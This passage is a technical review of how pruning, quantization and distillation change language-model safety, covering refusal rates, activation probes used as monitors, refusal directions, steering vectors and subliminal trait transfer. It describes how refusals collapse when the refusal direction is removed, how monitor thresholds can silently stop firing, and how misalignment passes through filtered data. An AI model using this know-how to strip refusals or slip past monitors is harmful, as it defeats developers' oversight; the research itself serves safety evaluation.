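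The affected images were hard to classify even without pruning. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab. Both figures were 9% for the other images.

A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), connected this pattern to bias. It examined classifiers that detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities and found that the images most affected by pruning disproportionately showed attributes that were rare in the training data. These images have little effect on an average over all faces.

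### An early comparison on language models

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compared pruning with quantization on three language models with 13 billion parameters: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. They halved each model's size either by 2:4 pruning or by rounding its weights to 8 bits, then tested it on eight dimensions, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and resistance to misleading inputs. Quantization lowered no score by 3 or more points out of 100. Pruning lowered scores on at least three dimensions by more than 5 points, though which dimensions depended on the model. It also improved some scores, such as Llama 2 Chat's resistance to one set of adversarial inputs.

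Halving the size is a mild test of quantization, so Hong and colleagues also tried 4 and 3 bits on Llama 2 Chat. At 4 bits, no score fell by more than 5 points. The ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ, partly because the model became better at recognising immoral actions described in evasive language. At 3 bits, GPTQ lowered the toxicity score by about 50 points, but the general knowledge score by only about 8. The 3-bit model answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10–60% for the versions with more bits, and seemed to ignore the instruction to avoid toxic content.

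Some of the apparent gains came from refusals. The 8-bit model looked fairer on an income-prediction task because it refused to answer more than half the time. Hong and colleagues therefore reported refusal rates next to the scores.

### Refusals after pruning

Removing whole layers can greatly reduce how often small models refuse unsafe prompts. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) used Block Influence to choose which layers to prune from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed two of 16 layers each from Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, four of 24 from SmolLM2 and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5. The models refused 66–97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards.

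Along with their refusals, these models lost at least 93% of their original scores in mathematics and in calling software functions. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by looking for set phrases and did not check whether the other replies were harmful, so some of the apparent compliance may have been useless text. When Llama lost only one layer, it kept at least 75% of its score on everything except mathematics.

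Most of the loss was not visible in a combined score that averages the share of unsafe prompts a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts it answers. The pruned models kept 75–85% of their original combined scores, but a model that never refuses anything scores 50%. Counting only the points above 50%, the pruned models kept 29–64%.

Developers usually retrain a model briefly after removing layers, and how often it refuses can depend on the training data. Dhoka and colleagues retrained each pruned model on replies written by its unpruned original. The original Qwen2.5 refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples brought this excessive caution back. Retraining without them gave a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A refusal rate measured before pruning therefore doesn't apply to the pruned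 model or to the retrained one that users would receive.

Unstructured pruning seems to affect refusals in stages. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used Wanda to prune a vision-language model. With 10% of the weights removed, 37.0% of responses were coherent refusals, 61.6% were coherent harmful replies and 1.4% were incoherent. The model's behaviour changed sharply between 30% and 50% pruning. At 50%, it complied less often, but mainly because more of its output was incoherent, so counting only harmful replies would make heavy pruning look like a safety improvement.

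In the same work, pruning half the weights in 30 components that seemed critical to refusal left a coherent refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% for randomly chosen components. A component that influences refusals in the original model therefore doesn't necessarily need to be protected from pruning.

Pruning can also increase refusals if developers select weights to remove for that purpose. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes weights associated with unsafe replies. On one set of harmful requests, the method raised the refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2% without further training. The percentage of weights removed is therefore not enough to predict whether refusals will rise or fall.

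### Bias, robustness and truthfulness

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, tested pruned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both semi-structured patterns in the comparison remove half the weights, but 4:8 allows more freedom than 2:4 in choosing them. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where higher is better:

| Version | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
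|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3% | 49.2% | 71.6% | 36.0% | 59.5% |
| Wanda, unstructured | 77.2% | 51.6% | 61.0% | 31.8% | 55.4% |
| Wanda, 4:8 | 75.0% | 48.7% | 57.3% | 46.2% | 56.8% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.6% | 42.2% | 47.3% | 72.0% | 55.3% |

The three averages are within 1.5 points of one another, but the 2:4 version did far worse on ethics and robustness than the other two. Its fairness score was twice the original's, which offset most of those losses in the average. Removing half the weights probably did not make the model fairer when it did so much damage elsewhere. A model that has trouble following the questions may give answers that no longer depend on the group mentioned in the question, as with a broken quantized Gemma that scored well on fairness tests.

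The damage also depended on the model. Qwen2.5 7B's score on the same ethics test fell by less than two points under every form of pruning, although its robustness fell by 6 to 14 points. When Lin and colleagues quantized the model to 4 bits instead, no score moved by more than 2.5 points.

These comparisons give little evidence about truthfulness. Lin and colleagues left out the truthfulness dimension of the benchmark they used, and *Decoding Compressed Trust* doesn't include truthfulness among its eight dimensions. Dhoka and colleagues measured factual knowledge, which is related. Their pruned models kept 57–87% of their original scores, but two of the unpruned models scored only 7 and 11 points above guessing. A model that scores well on factual knowledge can also still repeat popular falsehoods, so a knowledge score would not settle whether pruning preserves truthfulness.

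### Old sparse autoencoders on pruned models

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse the original model's autoencoder on its pruned versions. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B with the Wanda pruning method and compared the original autoencoders with new ones trained on the pruned models. For the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma, the original autoencoder explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, and the new one explained 88.3%.

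The original autoencoder did better on another measure. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions by 0.114 nats, compared with 0.219 for the new one. Setting a quarter of the original autoencoder's own weights to zero barely affected either result.

Gupte and colleagues tested all the autoencoders on the pruned model. Their results support reusing the old autoencoder instead of training a new one, but they don't show how much worse it works on the pruned model than on the original.

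Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) made that comparison in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. A published autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance in the original Gemma 3 1B's activations unexplained, and only 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. But the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text usefully. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct the activations of a broken model almost as well as those of a working one, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a finding about the original model's behaviour still holds.

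### Which features change

To see which features survive pruning, Borobia and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the original and pruned models. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the other autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions in the residual stream.

| Gemma 3 1B | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
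|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% pruned | 73.2% | 83.9% | 94 | 286 |
| 30% pruned | 52.1% | 66.9% | 333 | 822 |
| 60% pruned | 1.2% | 17.3% | over 1 million | 110,751 |

Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda always gave better perplexity at the same level of pruning. In Gemma 3, however, Wanda's perplexity was two to three times as high at 20% and 30% pruning, even though Wanda preserved more features.

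The most surprising result is that rare features survived pruning much better than common ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. The paper suggests that common features depend on weights that many other features share. If this is right, it would be good news for safety monitoring, because features for dangerous topics are often rare.

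But how the autoencoders were trained may explain some of the difference. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only 1–4% of their features, and the comparisons across pruning apparently used the same starting point for both autoencoders. A rare feature is active on few training examples, so training may leave it close to where it began. Two rare features that began at the same point would then match even if neither described the model well. Repeating the comparison with different starting points would test this.

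Borobia and colleagues also found that surviving and lost features had the same influence on the model's predictions. Removing one feature of either kind from the unpruned Gemma 3 changed the predictions by an average of about 0.7 nats, which is implausibly large for one feature out of 9,216. The procedure they describe replaces the activations with the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, so most of the 0.7 nats probably comes from reconstruction errors. If so, the test could not have detected a difference between surviving and lost features.

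A more direct test keeps the original autoencoder and checks whether each feature still responds to the same tokens. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, did this for Gemma 2 2B after magnitude pruning removed 16.2% of the weights. Perplexity rose only 6.1%, but just 38.6% of the active features kept a correlation above 0.9 with their original activations. Nearly all the others had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. A monitor that alerts when a feature crosses a threshold could therefore miss cases in the pruned model, even though the feature is still present.

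### Copied outputs and hidden abilities

Lin and colleagues also tested distillation by training Qwen2.5 3B on ordinary instructions to minimise the KL divergence between its token probabilities and those of Qwen2.5 7B. The student's scores rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. They attribute these gains to the teacher being more trustworthy. But the teacher scored lower on robustness and fairness than the student had before distillation, so the student can't have improved on these two measures just by becoming more like the teacher. Training on the same instructions without a teacher might have had a similar effect, but they report no such control.

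Models with matching outputs may also differ in what they could quickly learn to do. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another, the teacher, only on English. They then trained two students to match the teacher's outputs on both English and Korean text, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students ended up with almost the same output probabilities as the teacher.

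Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that had started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the others. The student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. A second experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, had the same result.

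Neither student wrote Korean, but only one would have needed a lot of training to do so. Comparing their outputs would not have revealed this difference. If people can download a model's weights and train them further, the amount of training needed to produce a hazardous ability matters more than whether the model already shows it.

The result suggests a way to make unlearning more thorough. Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the models with both abilities, then distilled each resulting model into a network with random weights. These students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the models that had only undergone unlearning. The method worked less well when the unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, one teacher still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, while a better teacher solved 1.3% of the unwanted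 problems and 80% of the wanted ones.

Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβ · N

θ stands for all the weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. A larger α removes more of the hidden ability but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation.

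Rounding to 4 bits can also bring back unlearned knowledge, because it undoes the small weight changes that unlearning made. Distilling into a student that starts from random weights should avoid this failure, since the student has no earlier weights to return to.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When teacher and student start from the same weights, the student can acquire traits that people can't see in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write only number sequences. They filtered out anything in the wrong format and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often.

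The same happened with other animals and with trees, and when the data consisted of code or step-by-step reasoning. Another teacher, trained on insecure code, had begun giving misaligned answers to general questions. It passed this tendency on too, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither people nor language models could reliably detect the trait in the data.

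The effect depended on whether the teacher and student had a shared origin. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier weights.

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs, if both started from the same weights. A simple case shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

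δ = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this change by Δ entry by entry and adding up the results gives

δ · Δ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

The dot product of the student's weight update with the teacher's can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the update that made the teacher favor owls also slightly shifted which numbers it generates, training a student with the same starting weights on those numbers will reproduce some of that update. A student with unrelated weights would learn to produce the numbers through different weight changes.

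The proof does not cover teachers that get their trait from a prompt, because their weights are the same as the student's and Δ is zero. It also does not cover the many steps of real training. The study later appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by Nature Asia, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and describe traits such as a favourite animal as simplistic.

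The student model's starting weights matter in both lines of work. In Lee and colleagues' work, a student that started from weights with a hidden ability in Korean kept that ability, although its teacher's outputs showed no sign of Korean. In Cloud and colleagues' work, students gained a trait that filtering the data could not remove, but only if their starting weights were closely related to the teacher's. To know what a distilled model may have inherited, a developer therefore needs to know where its starting weights came from as well as what data it trained on.

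Other researchers dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. LoRA is the method with two narrow matrices that Abitante and colleagues used for unlearning. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect was strongest when these matrices had a medium width, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1. But they could not examine OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because the company doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works. The mathematical argument above also doesn't depend on LoRA. "Artifact" may therefore be too strong a word for the general effect, although the results show that it is fragile in the open models.

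It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. For a teacher that loved wolves, these are the highest rates at which the student mentioned wolves, across all the widths in the comparison:

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Replies mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 50.4% |
| Qwen's default | None | 13.1% |
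| ChatGPT's name in place of Qwen's | The same | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT's name in place of Qwen's | Qwen's default | 1.0% |

When the prompts didn't match, the rates hardly varied with the width of the matrices, so they probably reflect how often the model mentions wolves under each prompt anyway. An auditor who tested the first student without a system prompt would have found little unusual, but the student mentioned wolves in half of its replies under the default prompt.

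## Probes, features and steering vectors moved to a quantized model

Developers can use probes, autoencoder features and steering vectors on a deployed model, for example to flag harmful requests or make replies less toxic. Researchers usually fit these tools to a 16-bit model's activations. If a company then serves a 4-bit version, the tools are applied to different activations from the ones they were fitted to.

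### Monitors on quantized and fine-tuned models

The largest test of frozen probes is mostly reassuring about quantization. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged to altered versions of those models. The probes detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording. Each probe reads the residual stream at the prompt's last token in one of six layers.

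Duan scored the probes by AUC, also called AUROC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Change to the model | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.5% | 0% |
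| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.0381 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of an NF4 model | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

NF4 is a 4-bit format whose values are unevenly spaced to suit weights that follow a bell curve. Probe AUC was never below 0.70 in the 840 quantization cases, but it was in about one in seven fine-tuning cases. However, the 840 cases are far from independent, because they come from only seven quantized models, each contributing 120 combinations of four tasks, six layers and five training samples. GPTQ, AWQ and the format with 8-bit activations were tested only on Qwen.

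Fine-tuning seems to move the information to other directions without erasing it. New probes that Duan trained on the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. An old probe can also be repaired without labels by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70.

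The labels in these tests describe the prompts, not the model's replies, so an unsafe request keeps its label even if the quantized model starts to comply with it. A stable AUC therefore shows that the activations still distinguish safe from unsafe requests, but not whether the model still refuses the unsafe ones.

### A refusal direction with a cosine of 0.996

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) estimated the refusal direction in two Llama chat models. They again used the difference between average activations, here on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They computed a direction at every layer and several token positions, then used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose the one that controlled refusals best. They repeated the procedure in compressed versions of the models.

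In every quantized version, the best direction came from the same layer and position as in the original model. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.996 for Llama 2 7B under both LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, and AWQ. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.990 under LLM.int8() and 0.994 under AWQ. For pruned versions, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90, but most of their directions came from a different layer or position, which may explain part of the difference.

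Removing the refusal direction from a compressed Llama 2 made it comply with many more harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Both interventions used a direction that the researchers had estimated in the compressed model itself. The experiment therefore shows that quantized models still have a direction that controls refusal, but it doesn't test whether the direction from the original model works in them.

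Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantization preserves safety because it preserves this mechanism. However, they report attack success rates only for models whose direction had changed, all of which were pruned. They also give a compression rate of 50% for every method. If the weights started at 16 bits, that would mean 8-bit weights even for AWQ, which developers usually apply at 4 bits, so the high cosines may not hold for 4-bit models.

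### How closely two estimates would agree anyway

A cosine between two estimated directions is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two estimates of the same direction would agree. Varshney (2026) raises this objection to the 0.996 figure in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* and derives a formula for the expected agreement.

Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations are a distance δ apart, and activations of each kind vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ in each of d dimensions. A researcher splits n prompts of each kind into halves and estimates the direction from each half by subtracting one average from the other. Each average is over n/2 prompts, so it has a variance of 2σ²/n in each dimension, and subtracting doubles this to 4σ²/n. Over all d dimensions, an estimate's expected squared length is therefore δ² + 4dσ²/n.

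The two halves share no prompts, so their noise cancels on average when the researcher multiplies the two estimates entry by entry and adds up the results. This leaves δ². Dividing by the squared length gives the expected cosine:

E[cos] ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

The separation ρ has to be measured. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Varshney found values between 33 and 61, depending on the layer. For Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096, n = 100 and the highest value measured in Qwen, ρ = 61.33, κ is 100 · 61.33² / 4,096, or about 92, and the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 4/92), or about 0.958. Two estimates from the same unchanged model would typically be about 17 degrees apart. Varshney calls this value the noise floor.

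The 4 in the formula comes from splitting the prompts. Using two separate samples of n prompts each would halve the noise, changing the 4 to a 2 and raising the expected cosine to 0.979.

Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 prompts of each kind for the 0.996, although Varshney writes that the sample size is unreported. At that size, the expected cosine is 0.967 for two halves of the sample and 0.983 for two full samples. If Llama separates the two kinds of prompt as well per dimension as Qwen does, ρ would be about 100 and the expected cosines would be 0.987 and 0.994. The published 0.996 is higher than all four values.

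That alone does not show that the direction stayed the same, because both versions of Llama processed the same prompts. An unusual prompt shifts both estimates the same way, and if this shared noise were large, the estimates could have a high cosine even if the underlying directions were quite different. But with a separation of ρ = 61.33 and 128 prompts, noise makes up less than 2% of an estimate's squared length. Even if the two versions shared all of it, the underlying directions would still have a cosine of about 0.996. This is only a rough check, because the value of ρ comes from another model. Varshney is right that researchers should report n and ρ, but the published cosine is still fairly good evidence that the direction barely changed.

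### A test at 8 and 4 bits

Varshney also tested whether quantization rotates the refusal direction of Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 89 prompts of each kind and simulated rounding of the weights. Rounding error varies in size from prompt to prompt, so a quantized model may give noisier estimates of the direction than the original. Varshney therefore computed the comparison value, or null, from the quantized model itself, by splitting the prompts in half 200 times and averaging the cosine between the directions estimated from the two halves.

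| Precision | Cosine with the 16-bit direction | Null within the quantized model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | No movement detected |
| INT4 | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | Rotation |

The INT4 cosine is 0.0156 below its null, which is three times the null's standard deviation across splits. Varshney required two standard deviations. The test is conservative because each half contains fewer prompts and the halves share none, both of which lower the null. It could therefore miss a small rotation, so the INT8 result doesn't prove that the direction stayed exactly the same.

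A detectable rotation may still be too small to matter. A cosine of 0.9647 corresponds to a rotation of about 15 degrees, which leaves 96% of the vector's length along the old direction. A monitor that reads the old direction should therefore lose little of its signal from the rotation alone.

### Shifted and weakened scores

After quantization, a monitor can still rank every harmful request above every harmless one but miss all the harmful ones. Suppose it raises an alarm for scores above 5, and two harmful requests score 6 and 8 while two harmless ones score 2 and 4. If quantization lowers every score by 4, the harmful requests score 2 and 4 and the harmless ones −2 and 0. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUC is still 1, but the monitor no longer raises any alarms.

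In a second kind of failure, the signal becomes weaker relative to unrelated variation, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more. Varshney constructed both failures in artificial data with 1,200 examples and 64 dimensions:

| Change | AUROC | Accuracy with the old threshold | Accuracy with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 73.5% | 71.9% |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% |
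| Signal reduced to 60% | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Signal reduced to 30% | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% |

The shift lowers accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance, but leaves the AUROC unchanged. A new threshold recovers 91% of the accuracy that retraining the probe would. After weakening, a new threshold recovers only 17% to 37%, so the developer would need a new probe.

A developer can distinguish the two failures by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a line that predicts each quantized score from the original score. A shift leaves the slope at 1 and moves the line up or down. Weakening lowers the slope, to 0.69 and 0.45 in the two examples.

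Varshney built these changes into the data, so they show what an AUROC can miss but aren't evidence of what quantization usually does. Quantization could plausibly shift a monitor's scores, because some formats add a constant offset to each group of weights, but how often this happens is unknown.

Duan's 840 cases show that probes usually still rank prompts well after quantization, but not that an alarm threshold chosen on the original model still works. Duan also measured the share of positive examples that a probe catches when 1% of negative ones raise false alarms, but reports it only for all updates together, two thirds of which involved fine-tuning. For the harmfulness probe, this share fell by a median of 10 percentage points, while the AUC fell by only 0.024. A developer should therefore count false alarms and missed positives on the quantized model before relying on an old threshold.

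### Features that change while perplexity improves

Sparse autoencoder features are less stable under rounding than Duan's probes. In the study that also pruned Gemma 2 2B, Duan rounded the model's weights to between 8 and 4 bits and applied an autoencoder trained on the original. For each of 7,144 active features, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the original and rounded models over 500,000 tokens.

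| Bits | Change in perplexity | Correlation above 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 to 0.9 | Correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though 18.7% of the features had degraded. The improvement is probably an artifact of the test text or the method, since perplexity rose at 8 and 6 bits. Feature survival fell steadily as the number of bits decreased. When Duan measured perplexity with longer contexts, the 6-bit model also had lower perplexity than the original, although only about half its features had survived.

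Perplexity can understate other losses too. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits. Ranking the rounding methods by perplexity gave almost the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they lost on factual questions. But with the best settings, perplexity rose by only 6–16%, while accuracy fell by 10–23%, mostly because the models lost rare facts.

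A feature's peak activation was the best single predictor of whether it would survive quantization. At 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Rare features were not more fragile once Duan controlled for activation strength. A monitor based on a feature with low peak activation therefore needs the most careful check after quantization.

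Rounding to 4 bits changed most features but hardly affected the probes, probably in part because the rounding methods differed. Duan used the simplest method for the features, and the resulting 46% rise in perplexity suggests heavy damage, whereas the monitor tests used formats designed to limit the error. The feature test is also stricter. A feature has to match its original activations across hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a probe only has to separate two groups of prompts at one position and can combine evidence from thousands of dimensions.

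The feature test is lenient in one respect because it uses correlation, which, like AUC, doesn't change if every activation halves or shifts by the same amount. A feature that passes could therefore still stop crossing its alarm threshold.

### Danger-related words in the Jacobian lens

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) compared six models at three precisions using the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes more likely in later text. They applied the lens just before the model began its reply and counted how many of the top 100 words at each layer were connected with danger, illegality or refusal. They then measured how well these counts separated 313 harmful requests from 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words. They also had the models answer the requests and used a trained grader to identify harmful replies.

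INT8 changed the AUC by at most 0.011 in any model. These are the results for INT4, in this case the NF4 format:

| Model | AUC, 16 bits → INT4 | Harmful replies, 16 bits → INT4 | Refusals, 16 bits → INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
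| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5% → 32.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4% → 87.5% | 0% → 0% |

In Qwen3 1.7B, the words separated the two kinds of request less well after rounding, but the model gave slightly fewer harmful replies. In the version without a refusal direction, the separation improved. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly undid the edit that had removed the direction and restored some refusals. There is little behavioural evidence of restored refusals, since the refusal count stayed at zero and the fall in harmful replies is about the size of its sampling error.

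The researchers also counted words connected with willingness to help. At INT4, these words became more closely associated with harmful requests in the three ordinary Qwen models. The researchers call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models, but none of these three models gave more harmful replies than before.

The behavioural scores can also mislead. The model with extra safety training usually began by saying that the request was illegal and then offered an alternative. The automatic count, which looked for set refusal phrases, recorded no refusals, and the grader may have treated some of the longer answers as harmful.

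Behaviour changed so little at INT4 that the experiment can't show whether the lens would reveal a large loss of refusals. Danger-related words still distinguished harmful requests in most of the quantized models, but the researchers calculated a new lens for each precision, so their results don't show whether a lens from the 16-bit model would still give the right readings.

### Steering vectors, refitted and carried over

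The same distinction matters for steering. A vector derived from the quantized model can show that steering still works on that model, but testing whether the original finding transfers requires applying the 16-bit model's vector to the quantized model.

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) used steering vectors to try to change the sentiment of replies or the length of written reasoning in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They refitted the vectors at each precision. The cosine similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for the INT8 vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for the NF4 vectors. Bhandari and Wade do not give a noise floor for these figures.

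Strong steering can reduce a model's other abilities, so the researchers compared these losses when steering had the same intended effect. For each of three models at each precision, they found the steering strength that produced a chosen change in sentiment, then measured how much accuracy on school mathematics problems fell at that strength. Steering reduced accuracy by 1.0 percentage point less in the INT8 models than in the originals, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 points more. That interval is within the 3-point margin they had set in advance for calling the losses equivalent. For NF4, the interval ran from 6.7 points less to 3.3 points more, which is too wide to tell whether the losses were equivalent.

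The quantized models needed 0.74 to 1.12 times the steering strength of the 16-bit model for the same effect, so a strength chosen for the 16-bit model may steer a quantized one too strongly or too weakly. However, all versions began to return empty replies at similar strengths, after their reasoning had been shortened by only 12–30%.

In one model, Mistral 7B, quantization reduced accuracy more than steering did. Before any steering, it solved 54.5% of the mathematics problems at 16 bits, 48.0% at INT8 and 36.5% at NF4. Steering seemed to reduce accuracy less at NF4 than at 16 bits, but the NF4 model also had less accuracy to lose.

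Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, provides the missing comparison for toxic language. Makarov steered two models with about 2 billion parameters, from the Gemma and Granite families, as they continued toxic texts, using either a single vector or a more complex map. The map groups activations into clusters and moves each token mainly according to its nearest clusters.

At the highest strength, steering with a 32-cluster map removed 88–92% of the toxicity that quantized models showed without steering. This held whether the map was fitted on the 16-bit model or, for NF4, on the quantized model itself. For both this map and the single vector, using the 16-bit fit on NF4 never led to significantly more toxicity than refitting. For the single vector, the 95% intervals allow an increase of at most 14% in the toxicity left after steering. At the highest strength, single-vector steering leaves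 15–24% of the original toxicity, so the increase is at most about 3% of the original.

This is good evidence that these steering effects transfer to NF4, although it covers only small models, short continuations and one behaviour. The final level of toxicity still needs to be measured again after quantization, because NF4 made unsteered Granite 12% more toxic. Gemma's toxicity rose by 8%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

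The evidence on refusal is thinner. Varshney applied the 16-bit refusal direction to quantized models and scored 45,000 replies, but withheld the rates because nobody had checked the keyword-based classifier against human judgement. The concern is reasonable, since the classifier had counted 37.5% of replies to harmless prompts as refusals in a pilot. In most of these, the model was apologising because a faulty prompt asked for a summary without including a text. After Varshney repaired the prompts, the rate fell to 5%.

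Varshney reports that removing the original direction greatly reduced refusals at every precision. This suggests the direction still influences refusal after quantization, but it doesn't show whether the effect stays the same size.

### How refusals can fall while the direction stays

Kadadekar found quantized models whose refusal rates had fallen sharply, although the cosine similarity between the old and new refusal directions stayed above 0.97. Several kinds of damage could produce this result. Suppose, for example, that later layers produce a refusal when an activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 6. In the original model, this component averages 10 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones.

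| What quantization does | Harmful requests, average | Harmless requests, average | Level needed for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Weakens the signal | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Shifts all activations | 5 | −3 | 6 |
| Makes single activations noisier | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Damages later layers | 10 | 2 | 11 |

The difference between the averages points in the same direction in every row, so the cosine is 1. Yet the model stops refusing typical harmful requests in three of the four damaged cases. In the noisier case, some harmful requests fall below 6 even though the average stays at 10.

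Plotting each prompt's component after quantization against its component before, then fitting a line, would separate most of these cases. A weaker signal lowers the slope, a shift moves the line up or down, and noise scatters the points around it. If the component doesn't change, the cause lies elsewhere, possibly in later layers, another part of the activation, or the software and formatting.

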